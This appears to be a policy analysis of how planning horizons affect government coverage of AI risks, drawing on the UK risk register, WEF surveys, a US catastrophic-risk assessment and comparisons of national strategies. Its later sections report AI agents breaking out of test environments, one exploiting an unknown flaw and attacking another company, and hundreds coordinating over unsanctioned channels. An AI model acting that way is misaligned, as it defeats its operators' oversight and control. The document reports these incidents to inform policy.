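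Factory planners have the same rule. Oracle's *Planning Horizons*, part of a manual for production software, tells them to choose a horizon that covers the cumulative lead time of all components, including engineering, purchasing and manufacturing. The total matters because a minister who counted only the three years needed to build the test facilities would wrongly conclude that a five-year window was ample. Running some of the steps in parallel would shorten the lead time, and in the hospital example saving one year would be enough to fit the window.

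National strategies seldom use rolling windows, so the condition is stricter. If a government looks ahead only when it writes a new plan, every R years, it will not consider a harm that falls just outside one plan until it writes the next. The window must then cover the lead time plus the interval between plans, so W ≥ L + R. Consecutive five-year plans do not meet this condition for any measure that takes time to build. For example, a harm in year 6 falls outside the first plan. Officials would first consider it when they write the second plan in year 5, so even a two-year measure would not be ready until year 7.

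The window also needs to allow for forecasting errors. If harm might come two years earlier than forecasters expect, the window needs to be two years longer. With a six-year lead time and a yearly review, that makes nine years (6 + 1 + 2). Only three of the seven plans from China, Britain and Canada had a horizon that long when their governments published them, and those horizons applied mostly to economic goals.

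Accumulation can also lengthen the lead time. Suppose the government with 200 services can move ten a year back from its supplier. If the supplier runs 20 services in year 4 and 100 in year 20, moving them all back would take two years in year 4 and ten years in year 20. A five-year window would be long enough at first but too short after year 10.

Some protections have to be ready well before the danger arrives. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that governments and companies must replace vulnerable encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, and even sooner for information that has to stay secret for a long time. An adversary can copy encrypted files now and decrypt them later. If replacement takes eight years and the files must stay secret for ten, work has to start 18 years before the computer exists.

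A late start matters more when the harm is irreversible. In the hospital example, patients would go without protection for a year, which is serious, but the tests would then begin to work. A government that was a year late in preventing a permanent loss of control over AI systems might get no second chance. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point about climate change in *A New Horizon* (2019). He said that its catastrophic effects would fall beyond the usual horizons of banks, investors and financial policymakers, and that once climate change was a clear danger to financial stability, it could already be too late to limit warming to two degrees.

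### Discounting as a softer filter

A five-year window gives full weight to a harm in year 5 and none to the same harm in year 6. Discounting instead reduces the weight a little each year. Governments use discounting mostly when they appraise particular projects, to compare costs and benefits that fall at different times, so it affects a national AI strategy indirectly, through decisions about which protective measures to fund.

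Officials discount a cost or benefit in year t by multiplying it by 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), issued in February, set the British rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years. The government has since cut it to 3%, as the University of York (2026) announced in November. A measure might cost £52 million today and prevent £100 million of damage in year 20. At 3.5%, that damage counts as £50.3 million, so the measure appears to cost more than it is worth. At 3%, the damage counts as £55.4 million, and the measure is worth funding.

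With discounting, a distant harm can still count if it is large enough, whereas a cut-off excludes it whatever its size. At a 3% annual discount rate, £200 million of damage in year 20 carries more weight than £100 million today. Under the February guidance, even a harm in year 60 kept about 15% of its weight.

The old 3.5% rate included one percentage point for catastrophic risk, which covered unpredictable disruptions such as natural disasters. This allowance makes sense for a road, which may bring little benefit if a catastrophe intervenes, but much less sense for a project meant to limit the catastrophe, because such a project is worth most when things go badly. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the independent review behind the cut to 3%, recommended a rate of only 1.5% for projects that insure society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness and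 counter-terrorism. If measures against a severe AI risk qualified for that rate, the £100 million of damage in year 20 would count as about £74 million.

### When a short window excludes nothing

A short window can still cover a risk that forecasters expect soon, such as the severe harm by 2030 in one of the British government's scenarios, though it may leave too little time to respond. The case for longer windows is therefore weaker for people who expect transformative AI very soon, and they have more reason to want shorter lead times.

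A risk can also be so damaging that it ranks high over any period. Boyd and Wilson (2023) estimated in *Risk Analysis* that several existential risks have a higher expected toll over a single year than all the other risks that governments commonly assess, even counting only people alive today. A one in 10,000 annual chance of five million deaths averages 500 deaths a year, while a one in ten annual chance of a flood that kills 200 people averages 20. Yet the five national risk assessments they examined each appeared to include few existential or global catastrophic risks, if any. If their estimates are roughly right, the short window can't be the main reason for the omission, at least where officials compare expected harm. But Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that the probabilities are highly uncertain.

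They also ranked six hypothetical risks under different assumptions, and the order changed in seven of eight analyses. They varied the horizon (one year or 50 years), the discount rate, the severity of the scenario and the decision rule, so the result does not show how much the horizon matters by itself.

Planners with a short time window can still catch a risk that builds up gradually if they count what has already accumulated. The government with 200 services could notice in year 4 that 20 of them depended on one supplier and that the number was growing by five a year. It could then set a limit of, say, 40 services per supplier without looking 16 years ahead. If it applied that limit every year, the build-up would stop in year 8, even if its strategy never covered more than the next 12 months.

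Governments can also plan by conditions instead of dates, for example by requiring stricter controls once an AI system passes a certain capability test. Officials then don't have to predict when that will happen, but they still need enough lead time to set up the controls. If that takes three years, the test has to detect the capability at least three years before it can do serious harm.

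## What changes when governments and experts lengthen the window

If a short window screens out risks through arrival, accumulation or lead time, a longer window should bring some of them back. Two cases allow a rough check. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 risks using a panel's scores over two years and over ten, and AI is near the bottom of the two-year ranking but near the top of the ten-year one. The British government lengthened its assessment window for accidents and natural hazards in 2023, but it removed slow-building risks from the assessment at the same time, and its main list still has no entry for loss of control over AI.

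### AI over two years and over ten

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, surveys people in business, government, academia and civil society every year. More than 1,300 answered for the 2026 edition, published in January. One of the risks they assessed, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", covers intended and unintended harm from AI to individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies.

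Respondents gave each risk a severity score from 1 to 7 for each period, based on the damage it could do worldwide to people, economic output or natural resources. The organisers averaged the scores and ranked the risks. The table shows seven of the 33 risks.

| Risk | Rank over two years (to 2028) | Rank over ten years (to 2036) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 | Up 25 |
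| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 | Up 24 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 | Up 21 |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies, such as quantum computing | 33 | 25 | Up 8 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 | Up 3 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 | Down 2 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as trade wars and sanctions | 1 | 19 | Down 18 |

AI rose more places in the ranking than any other risk, but only one more than biodiversity loss, whose severity score worsened the most. When many risks have similar scores, a small increase can move a risk up several places, so ranks can exaggerate a change. But AI's score also rose by one of the largest amounts, and AI didn't climb just because other risks fell, since respondents expected only geoeconomic confrontation to become less severe.

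The environmental risks that rose alongside AI build up over decades, so the pattern is roughly what one would expect if a short window hides slow-building harm. But it is weak evidence for the arrival formula, because respondents scored severity, not probability. Someone who gave AI a 3 for 2028 may have thought serious harm was unlikely by then, or may have been certain of mild harm.

AI's rank has barely changed between editions. It ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten in the 2024 edition, then 31st and sixth in 2025. The two-year period ended in 2026 in the 2024 edition and ends in 2028 in the 2026 edition. If respondents in 2024 had expected severe harm around a particular year, AI should have begun to climb the two-year ranking as that year approached, but it didn't. Perhaps respondents think of AI as a danger that is always some way off, or perhaps wars and trade disputes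 worried them more each time. The panel also changes every year, and the number of risks fell from 34 to 33 after 2024, so a difference of a place or two means little.

### Why AI came eighth for 2026

Another result from the survey complicates the jump from 30th to fifth. When the organisers asked which single risk was most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, 22 places higher than its rank over two years. If the rankings depended only on how far away respondents thought a harm was, AI should have ranked lower over one year than over two.

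The scoring rules explain at least part of the difference. Only 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, chose AI, but that was enough for eighth place because the votes were spread thinly after the first few risks. Cyber insecurity came ninth and inequality tenth, each with 3%. A small group with strong views can lift a risk well up the list when each respondent chooses only one, but has less influence when everyone's scores are averaged.

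In a hypothetical panel of 100 people, four give AI a severity of 7 and choose it as the top risk, while the other 96 give it a 3, for an average of 3.16. All 100 give inflation a 4, but nobody chooses it as the top risk. Inflation then ranks above AI by average severity but below it by first choices, even if both questions cover the same period.

The World Economic Forum gives two possible reasons why respondents ranked AI only 30th over two years. They may see the harm as still relatively distant, or they may count it under more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Someone who expects AI-generated propaganda to disrupt an election in 2027 could reasonably record that concern under misinformation, which ranked second over two years. Cyber insecurity, which AI also makes worse, ranked sixth. If the second explanation is right, the two-year list covers more AI risk than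 AI's own rank suggests, because some AI harms are near the top under other names.

Respondents were also fairly relaxed about technological risks as a whole. 32% expected the next two years to be calm or stable for these risks, and 18% expected the same of the next decade. That was still the most optimistic ten-year outlook for any category of risk.

AI specialists can take a much darker view, even over a short period. In a survey of experts from the University of Queensland (2026), respondents judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acted over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than 100 billion US dollars, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others, which may account for some of the high estimates.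 The two surveys also asked different questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to expertise. But these respondents reported grave risks even within a five-year window.

A perception survey measures what a panel worries about. It can't show that the panel is right, or that a government with a ten-year window would rank AI fifth. But unlike any comparison of two national strategies, this survey had the same people score the same risks over both periods, so a difference in membership can't explain the jump.

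### Britain's move from two years to five

The British government assesses its most serious risks in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. In the 2023 edition, officials lengthened the assessment window for non-malicious risks from two years to five but kept it at two years for malicious ones. They explained in the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* that they could assess non-malicious risks with confidence over the longer period.

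The change followed a two-year review of the method, in which the government drew on a special inquiry by the House of Lords and criticism from the Royal Academy of Engineering. In its December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the Lords committee had complained about needless secrecy. The 2023 register also contained more declassified information than any earlier edition.

Lengthening the window from two years to five would move a constant risk up by at most one band in the 2026 register. Officials place each risk in one of five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A constant risk of 0.4% a year has a 0.8% chance of happening within two years and a 2% chance within five, so it moves up one band. A constant risk of 1% a year goes from 2% to just under 5% and stays in the same band. No constant risk could rise by two bands, because the longer window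 multiplies its likelihood by at most 2.5, and the upper limit of each middle band is five times its lower limit. A growing risk could rise further, but officials would have to forecast the growth.

The extension did not affect AI-enabled attacks, because the window for malicious risks is still two years. The main change for AI in that edition was that officials limited the register to acute risks, which they said would make it easier for emergency planners to use. They promised a separate process for the rest. According to Tech Monitor, AI featured in the register for the first time in 2023. It was not one of the 89 risks that officials assessed. Britain therefore extended its window while narrowing the kinds of risk it looked for, and only the longer window makes the register more likely to cover slow-building risks.

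### What each British document commits anyone to do

The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes a system in which each risk in the register has a lead department. That department assesses the risk's likelihood and impact over the next two to five years, and must make sure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery are in place. It works from a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of an event after officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic, that means up to half of the population falling ill. Local emergency planners then use the register to decide which risks to prepare for in their own areas.

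The separate process for slow-building risks produced its first document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, in July 2025, two years after officials promised it. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it using futures workshops, existing government scenarios and maps of how one risk affects another. They set no single assessment window. They suggest that organisations choose several chronic risks, imagine how these might combine, and trace the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. In their example, AI-designed ransomware spreads while a shortage of skilled staff leaves firms unable to defend themselves.

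This approach suits harm that accumulates, but it requires much less of officials. The UK Government says the document is a snapshot in time, meant to complement existing plans rather than replace them. The mitigations are examples that "may not represent current government policy". One of the 26 risks, end-to-end encryption, has no chapter because its implications are under review. Ministers plan to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

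The two documents have one firm link. According to the UK Government, whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, appear in it and worsen it. The department responsible for cyber attacks, for example, must consider what AI adds to them. This gives the long-term list some influence over short-term plans, but only where a chronic risk contributes to an emergency. Owners of acute risks would not have to plan for growing dependence on one supplier unless it caused an outage.

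In April 2026, Berry published a letter from herself and three other MPs, *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026), which asked for risks from Britain's lack of digital sovereignty to be added. The Chronic Risks Analysis already had an entry on the dominance of global technology companies, so the MPs evidently thought a place on the register was worth having. Three months later the government added "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and two entries on data infrastructure. These are sudden failures that dependence on a few suppliers could make worse, but the dependence itself stayed in the Chronic Risks Analysis.

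### Loss of control and the 2026 register

On 20 February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied five days later in *Artificial Intelligence* but did not commit to including them. He said the government kept all the risks under review, that the previous register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. He added that the technology department had its own AI risk register, which included loss of control.

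Answering a related question in March, a technology minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security".

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks in the register of 14 July. The new entries named in the announcement and the official guide account for all seven. They concern interference in democracy; cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems; failures of digital and data infrastructure; disruption to criminal justice; and accidental damage to the gas network. The register did not add a loss-of-control scenario. AI appears as something that makes other risks worse, above all cyber attacks.

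Officials take those attacks seriously even over a two-year window. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that they put the chance of a major cyber attack on water infrastructure at 5–25%, with up to 200 deaths and 400 other casualties. They gave the attack on data centres the same scores.

The window is a less convincing explanation for the absence of loss of control. The register has a band for risks with a likelihood below 0.2%, so low probability alone doesn't exclude a risk. Officials would also have to decide which window applied. An AI system could escape its operators' control without anyone intending harm, so they would presumably classify this as an accident and use the five-year window.

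The distance argument weakened further about a week after the register came out, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken out of a test area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, writes that the agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. The incident was a discrete event of the type that the government had left out of the register that same month, though it was far from a permanent loss of control and did not do the kind of national damage that the register requires.

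Two explanations fit the record better than a short window does. Officials had classed AI as a chronic risk, so they may have considered it covered elsewhere, as Jarvis's answer suggests. Or they may have been unable to write a reasonable worst-case scenario for something without precedent. The government also omits some highly sensitive risks from the published version, so the classified assessment may contain more.

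### A 30-year assessment in the United States

The US Congress chose a much longer window in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which it passed as part of that year's defence bill. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess threats of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, and to update the assessment at least every ten years. RAND, an American research organisation, published the first assessment in October 2024.

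RAND's American analysts covered six threats: asteroid and comet strikes, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. They warned that AI could destabilise economies, governments and critical infrastructure, and worsen other threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. They also considered human disempowerment, a transformative risk that is missing from the British register.

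The 30-year window doesn't fully explain why the assessment covered AI. Congress had asked specifically about catastrophes and named emerging technologies among the threats to examine, so an assessment of global catastrophes over five years might have included AI as well. The window probably mattered more for climate change, because much of the worst damage lies decades ahead.

A 30-year horizon updated every ten years leaves enough time to build any protection that takes up to 20 years. For AI, the ten-year interval is the weaker part of the design, because the law would allow an assessment from 2024 to stand until 2034. Narayan (2026) told the British parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*, published in September 2026, that the length of cyber tasks leading AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A description of AI's capabilities can become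 obsolete well within one parliamentary term, long before a ten-year update is due.

Along with the assessment, Congress requires officials to add to federal emergency plans a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, and to test it in an exercise. The British analysis of chronic risks covers a wider range of harm but has no equivalent requirement.

### Whether a separate list leads to action

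A separate list can help if it gives a neglected risk its own staff and method, but it can do harm if ministers assume that listing a risk is enough to address it. Both have happened in Britain so far.

A year after the Chronic Risks Analysis, the government described AI as bringing "large, overlapping risks to the UK's economy, jobs, and social trust". In the Cabinet Office report on its resilience plan, it said it would "continue to explore the challenges" and build resilience, but that passage gives no deadline or measure of progress. The same report describes much firmer plans for biological risks. A 2023 strategy aims to make Britain resilient to them by 2030, and departments are due to deliver its medium-term commitments by 2028. The Cabinet Office put the funding for a new network of biosecurity centres at £1.83 billion.

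Pandemics are on the acute list and AI is on the chronic one, but this may not explain the difference in their funding. Ministers had recently seen the damage Covid-19 did, and a risk that has just killed large numbers of people would attract money however it was classified.

The government has also acted on AI outside both lists. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, grew out of commitments made at an international summit in 2023, two years before the Chronic Risks Analysis. In September 2026 Narayan reported that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The money came from the Defence Investment Plan, and Narayan did not link it to either list in his statement.

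Most of that statement was about events of the summer, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself did things their operators neither intended nor expected. One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels they were not meant to have. Narayan stressed that this all happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented it.

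The government's language then became more specific. In October it said it would explore strengthening its cyber security bill and the rules around it to protect hospitals and utilities from emerging AI risks, expressly including loss of control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It also said it would look at how companies could report near misses. Officials had begun planning how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which they thought could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to.

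Loss of control thus became a subject for possible legislation less than eight months after a minister had addressed it by referring to another department's register. The assessment windows stayed the same throughout, but officials could now point to incidents, and politicians were pressing them. By the end of July, more than 125 lawmakers had backed a campaign to have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, formally recognised as a security threat. The effect of the incidents can't be separated from that of the campaign.

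If defences against a risk take years to build, a government that waits for an incident before noticing the risk will be exposed while it builds them. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out ten gaps in Britain's protection against advanced AI. Among other things, the government lacked a statutory right of access to models for testing, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. Filling the gaps would mean drafting and passing laws, then finding people to enforce them. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI development could outpace human control (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

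## Whether strategies with longer horizons cover more risks

No study has tested whether national AI strategies with longer horizons cover more risks. But researchers have analyzed the strategies for other purposes, and comparing their findings with the strategies' dates gives little support to the idea that short horizons are the main reason serious risks are missing. China's 13-year plan covers the dangers of advanced AI less than Britain's ten-year plan does, and an American plan with no end date funds research on controlling AI. Several of the harms that governments neglect most are already happening.

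### What researchers found in the texts

Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements by African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. They distinguished "proximate" safety concerns, which arise from AI systems already in use, from "structural" ones, which are longer-term and harder for one country to deal with. Disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime are proximate, while the concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight and AI that pursues harmful goals are structural.

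When governments raised safety at all, they overwhelmingly meant immediate concerns. Iluobe and Selvan found little about the concentration of power, technological dependence or the risks of more capable AI in either the strategies or the statements. All 14 strategies strongly emphasized development. The researchers rated two strategies high on safety (Nigeria's and Morocco's), five medium-high, one medium and six low.

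The ratings cover all safety concerns together, so a strategy could get a high rating without mentioning any structural risk. They also depend on judgement, and Iluobe and Selvan don't report checking whether different readers would give the same ratings. Some of the sorting of risks into proximate and structural is debatable. Kenya's strategy lists platform power and "data colonialism" among its governance challenges, and both look structural. Labour-market disruption counts as proximate, although a lasting loss of jobs could take many years to develop.

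In a much larger sample of 74 national strategies, Faveri and Bhasin found that 71 supported national AI research and 68 called for ethical AI use, but only 23 had human rights among their goals, and even fewer had national security. Their codebook has no code for AGI, loss of control, concentration of power or any other long-run danger. The closest codes are for plans to anticipate changes in the labour market or in society, and for the goal of making AI safe and secure. A coder could only have filed a warning about AGI under general safety.

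The codebook has no code for long-run dangers, which is weak evidence that few governments discussed them. Faveri and Bhasin built the codebook from patterns they noticed as they read, so they would probably have added a code if many governments had discussed such dangers at length. But they were looking for goals, methods and principles, and could easily have missed a few sentences about a distant risk in a long document about research funding and skills.

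*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) looked for AGI in official documents from 11 countries and the European Union and reported that none of them addressed it. This result depends heavily on which documents the study included. For China, it used rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, but not the 2017 development plan. For the United States, it used two memos that tell federal agencies how to use and buy AI. For the UK, it used the January 2025 action plan and a House of Lords bill, but not the 2021 strategy, in which ministers discuss AGI by name. Most laws and purchasing rules deal with systems that already exist, so it is unsurprising that they don't mention AGI.

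Searching for the term "AGI" also misses some passages about the same danger. The EU's AI Act does not mention AGI, but its preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable models, along with models that copy themselves. Russia's national strategy, which the study also covers, discusses "strong" AI that could think and adapt as a person does, and warns that creating it might have negative consequences. Koundouri and colleagues acknowledge that AGI has no consistent operational definition. They suggest that AGI may be absent from the documents because lawmakers think existing laws are adequate, or because they see no need for special laws until somebody has built it.

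How a country is classified can depend on which of its documents is used. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* puts the United States in a group of growth-oriented countries based on its 2025 action plan, but notes that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different group. A study of risk coverage therefore has to compare documents of the same type, or it will measure differences between laws and strategies rather than between governments.

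### Neglected harms that are not distant

The largest studies cover governance documents of all types, most of them American. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) assessed 684 US federal documents, both proposed and enacted, for coverage of 24 AI risks. An AI model scored each document from one to three for each risk. A document got the top score only if it described specific measures against the risk, typically in a paragraph or more. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it got the top score.

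System security, robustness and failures of governance received the most attention. Documents rarely mentioned environmental harm, the devaluation of human effort or interactions between AI agents, and those that did usually gave little detail. MIT, which mapped about 1,000 documents from the same archive, also found the centralisation of power among the least-covered risks. It warns that the AI model used for the mapping tended to count a risk as covered when a document only used the language of governance, so actual coverage may be even lower.

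Distance in time does not seem to be the main reason strategies neglect some risks. Some neglected risks are distant, but others are already present, since data centres consume large amounts of electricity and companies run AI agents in groups. MIT suggests that coverage may instead reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether technical or legal frameworks for it exist, and how directly it fits established regulatory concepts. Privacy does well on all three, since many countries had privacy laws and regulators long before generative AI.

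*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a study of 21 governance instruments, came to a similar conclusion. The instruments mostly covered risks that existing institutions could already handle. Eleven risks had almost no coverage in any of the instruments, including the loss of human skills and the monitoring of AI systems for deceptive behaviour. How far off a risk is does not explain both gaps, because people can lose skills as soon as they stop practising them, even if deceptive AI may sound futuristic.

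Neither the American corpus nor the 21 instruments can show whether national strategies with longer horizons cover more risks, because a bill or memo usually has no planning horizon and the officials who write it may leave wider risks to others. But these documents do show that a document can omit a risk for reasons that would remain even if every government planned 30 years ahead.

### Comparing horizons with coverage

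The table compares seven strategies, three of which have not yet been described in detail. Russia's strategy, which President Putin approved by decree in October 2019, runs to 2030. Kenya's covers 2025 to 2030. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, has no end date. A strategy counts as covering AGI or loss of control if it treats either as a danger, whatever term it uses.

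| Strategy | Years ahead | AGI or loss of control as a danger | Other slow-building risks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 | 13 | No; general AI is a research topic | Changes in employment | Retraining; monitoring of AI security |
| Russia, 2019 | 11 | Yes, as "strong" AI | Dependence on foreign technology | Research towards strong AI; preference for Russian technology |
| UK, 2021 | 10 | Yes, as AGI | Semiconductor supply | Studies of long-term risks; review of supply chains |
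| China, AI Plus, 2025 | 10 | No | Job losses | Assessment of employment risks |
| UK, 2025 | 5 | No | Dependence on foreign AI companies | New unit to back British AI companies |
| Kenya, 2025 | 5 | Little | Job losses, platform power, foreign control of data | Listed as governance challenges |
| United States, 2025 | No end date | Partly, through research on AI control | Job losses | Research programme; workforce studies and retraining |

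Of the six strategies with dates, two of the four with long horizons cover AGI as a danger, and neither of the two with short horizons does. The window theory predicts this pattern, but the sample is tiny. If two of the six covered AGI for reasons unrelated to their horizons, both would have long horizons 40% of the time. The seven strategies were also chosen for contrast, so even a clear pattern among them could not be generalized to other countries' strategies.

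The strategy with the longest horizon is the hardest to reconcile with the theory that longer horizons cover more risks. In 2017 China's State Council set out a 13-year plan that called for research on the mathematics of general AI, but it did not discuss what might go wrong if that research succeeded. It directed officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term. Although the plan had an explicit category for long-term risks, it did not address loss of control over advanced AI, beyond a general aim of keeping AI safe and controllable.

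Russia's strategy says that strong AI could have harmful effects, but it has no safeguards specific to strong AI and makes creating it an aim of basic research. Counting only mentions of the risk would give Russia and Britain the same score, although the British government responded to the risk by studying it.

A plan can fund research on a problem that may become serious later without setting a distant target date. America's plan has no end date, but it includes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model) and on methods for controlling AI systems. It also calls for a research hub to study AI's effects on work, including scenarios for different levels of impact. Similarly, the 15 actions in Singapore's 2023 strategy cover only three to five years, but Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a Dutch comparison of four countries' AI policies,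 names AI safety as one of Singapore's main themes.

A strategy's horizon has even less connection with whether it covers slow-building risks. Governments with five-year plans and those with plans of ten years or more both worry about jobs or foreign suppliers. Dependence on suppliers probably gets attention because it is tied to international rivalry. Chatham House observes that for most countries national security is a pressing reason to invest in domestic AI. Politicians who want their own supercomputers and AI companies have a reason to mention the risk of relying on another country's, regardless of how long their plans run.

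Hardly any of the seven strategies treat the concentration of power as a danger. Kenya's comes closest, as it discusses concerns about platforms. In 2021, British ministers expected AI to help shift the distribution of global power, but presented this mainly as an opportunity for Britain.

### Strategies from the same year

When strategies share an end date, those written later have shorter horizons, which can distort comparisons between strategies from different years. If governments covered AGI only in strategies written after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, shorter horizons would appear to improve coverage even if the horizon had no effect. The difference in dates could also hide a real benefit of longer horizons.

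Comparing strategies published in the same year avoids this difficulty. Kenya and Egypt both published strategies in 2025 that run to 2030, yet Iluobe and Selvan rated Kenya's medium-high on safety and Egypt's low. The length of the horizon can't explain this difference. The ratings for other African countries fit slightly better with the idea that longer horizons cover more risks. Ghana's ten-year strategy got a medium-high rating, while Benin's, for 2023 to 2027, and Zambia's, for 2024 to 2026, got low ones. But the three countries differ in many other ways, and the ratings mostly reflect proximate risks, which are relevant even to a two-year plan.

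A better test would be fairly easy. Faveri and Bhasin include 18 strategies from 2019, more than from any other year. A researcher could record each strategy's end date and whether it covers AGI, lasting job loss, concentrated power or dependence on suppliers, then check whether strategies with longer horizons cover more of these risks. Eighteen strategies would be too few to detect a small effect but should be enough to detect a large one.

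### AGI in Britain's ten-year plan

The UK's 2021 AI strategy is the clearest case of a government covering a risk it expected to fall outside its planning horizon. In the governance chapter, the government wrote that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring to Britain and the world. "Non-aligned" means that the system's aims differ from those of people.

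The plan's end date did not determine which risks it mentioned. It discussed AGI even though ministers were not predicting that AGI would arrive by 2031. They noted that researchers had been making bold promises since the 1950s, and that the results had always remained "about 20 years away". Twenty years from 2021 would be 2041, a decade after the plan ended. Ministers said their first focus was on the effects of existing systems, and that AI could disrupt society long before AGI arrived. But they also thought it critical to take the possibility of AGI seriously and to steer the technology in a peaceful direction.

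The actions that follow are modest. Besides the horizon scanning in its action table, the government promised to:

- coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including how much technical expertise the government had and whether research infrastructure would be worth the cost;
- monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly;
- work with national security officials and leading researchers to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks;
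- consider both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

These are all ways of finding out more, and none commits the government to a safeguard, such as testing advanced models before release or preparing for an AI system that people cannot shut down. Only the last two of the chapter's ten listed actions are about long-term or catastrophic risks. The summary of the same commitment at the front of the document is less focused on catastrophic risks, because it pairs reducing them with finding out how the public sector can "safely advance AI".

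This could be a milder effect of the horizon, in which ministers mention a distant risk but see no need to act on it yet. A simpler explanation is that in 2021 there were few established ways to test an AI model for dangerous behaviour, and a government that knows little about a risk would sensibly start by studying it. The work also had some value later, if only because officials had a mandate to follow the subject when AI began to improve quickly.

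The British action plan of 2025 seems to support the window theory, but too much else changed at the same time to tell what effect the shorter horizon had. The plan covers five years instead of ten and no longer mentions AGI. However, a different party was in power, and it had asked Matt Clifford for ways to use AI to increase growth. The government's institute for testing advanced models had also been running for over a year, so ministers no longer needed a general strategy to assign responsibility for AGI. Koundouri and colleagues note that the 2025 plan relies on the institute to keep Britain's lead in AI safety.

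### Forecasts of AGI and the attention it receives

Changes in the forecasts provide a second test. China's 2017 plan had an end date of 2030, well before most experts at the time expected AGI. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, 352 AI researchers gave, in aggregate, an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061, which was 31 years after the plan's end date. In a similar survey in 2023, the even-chance date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

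Some recent forecasts are much shorter. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of policy proposals, says AI smarter than humans will probably arrive within one to ten years. Counted from 2026, that means 2027 to 2036. The earliest of these dates fall within plans that end in 2030, and nearly all fall within China's AI Plus policy, which runs to 2035. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a think-tank exercise, considers AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years. The dangers it lists include loss of control and the gradual displacement of people from decision-making.

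If the planning horizon were the main reason governments left AGI out, coverage should have grown as the forecast dates for AGI moved closer. It did grow for a while. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the change in statements by the G7, a group of large advanced economies. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, G7 members agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that covered biological threats, security and even models that might replicate themselves.

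Coverage of AI risks then shrank. The G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety", and its main concerns are power grids and missing out on the technology. Kraus found the same shift elsewhere. The British summit in 2023 had focused on safety, but the Paris summit of February 2025 concentrated on economic opportunity. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI. The dates predicted in forecasts had not moved later, so a planning horizon of the same length should have covered more of the risk.

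American states kept passing AI laws, and the institutes that test models kept working together. Attention to AI risks returned in Britain in 2026 after AI agents escaped from test environments, although the government hadn't changed its planning horizon.

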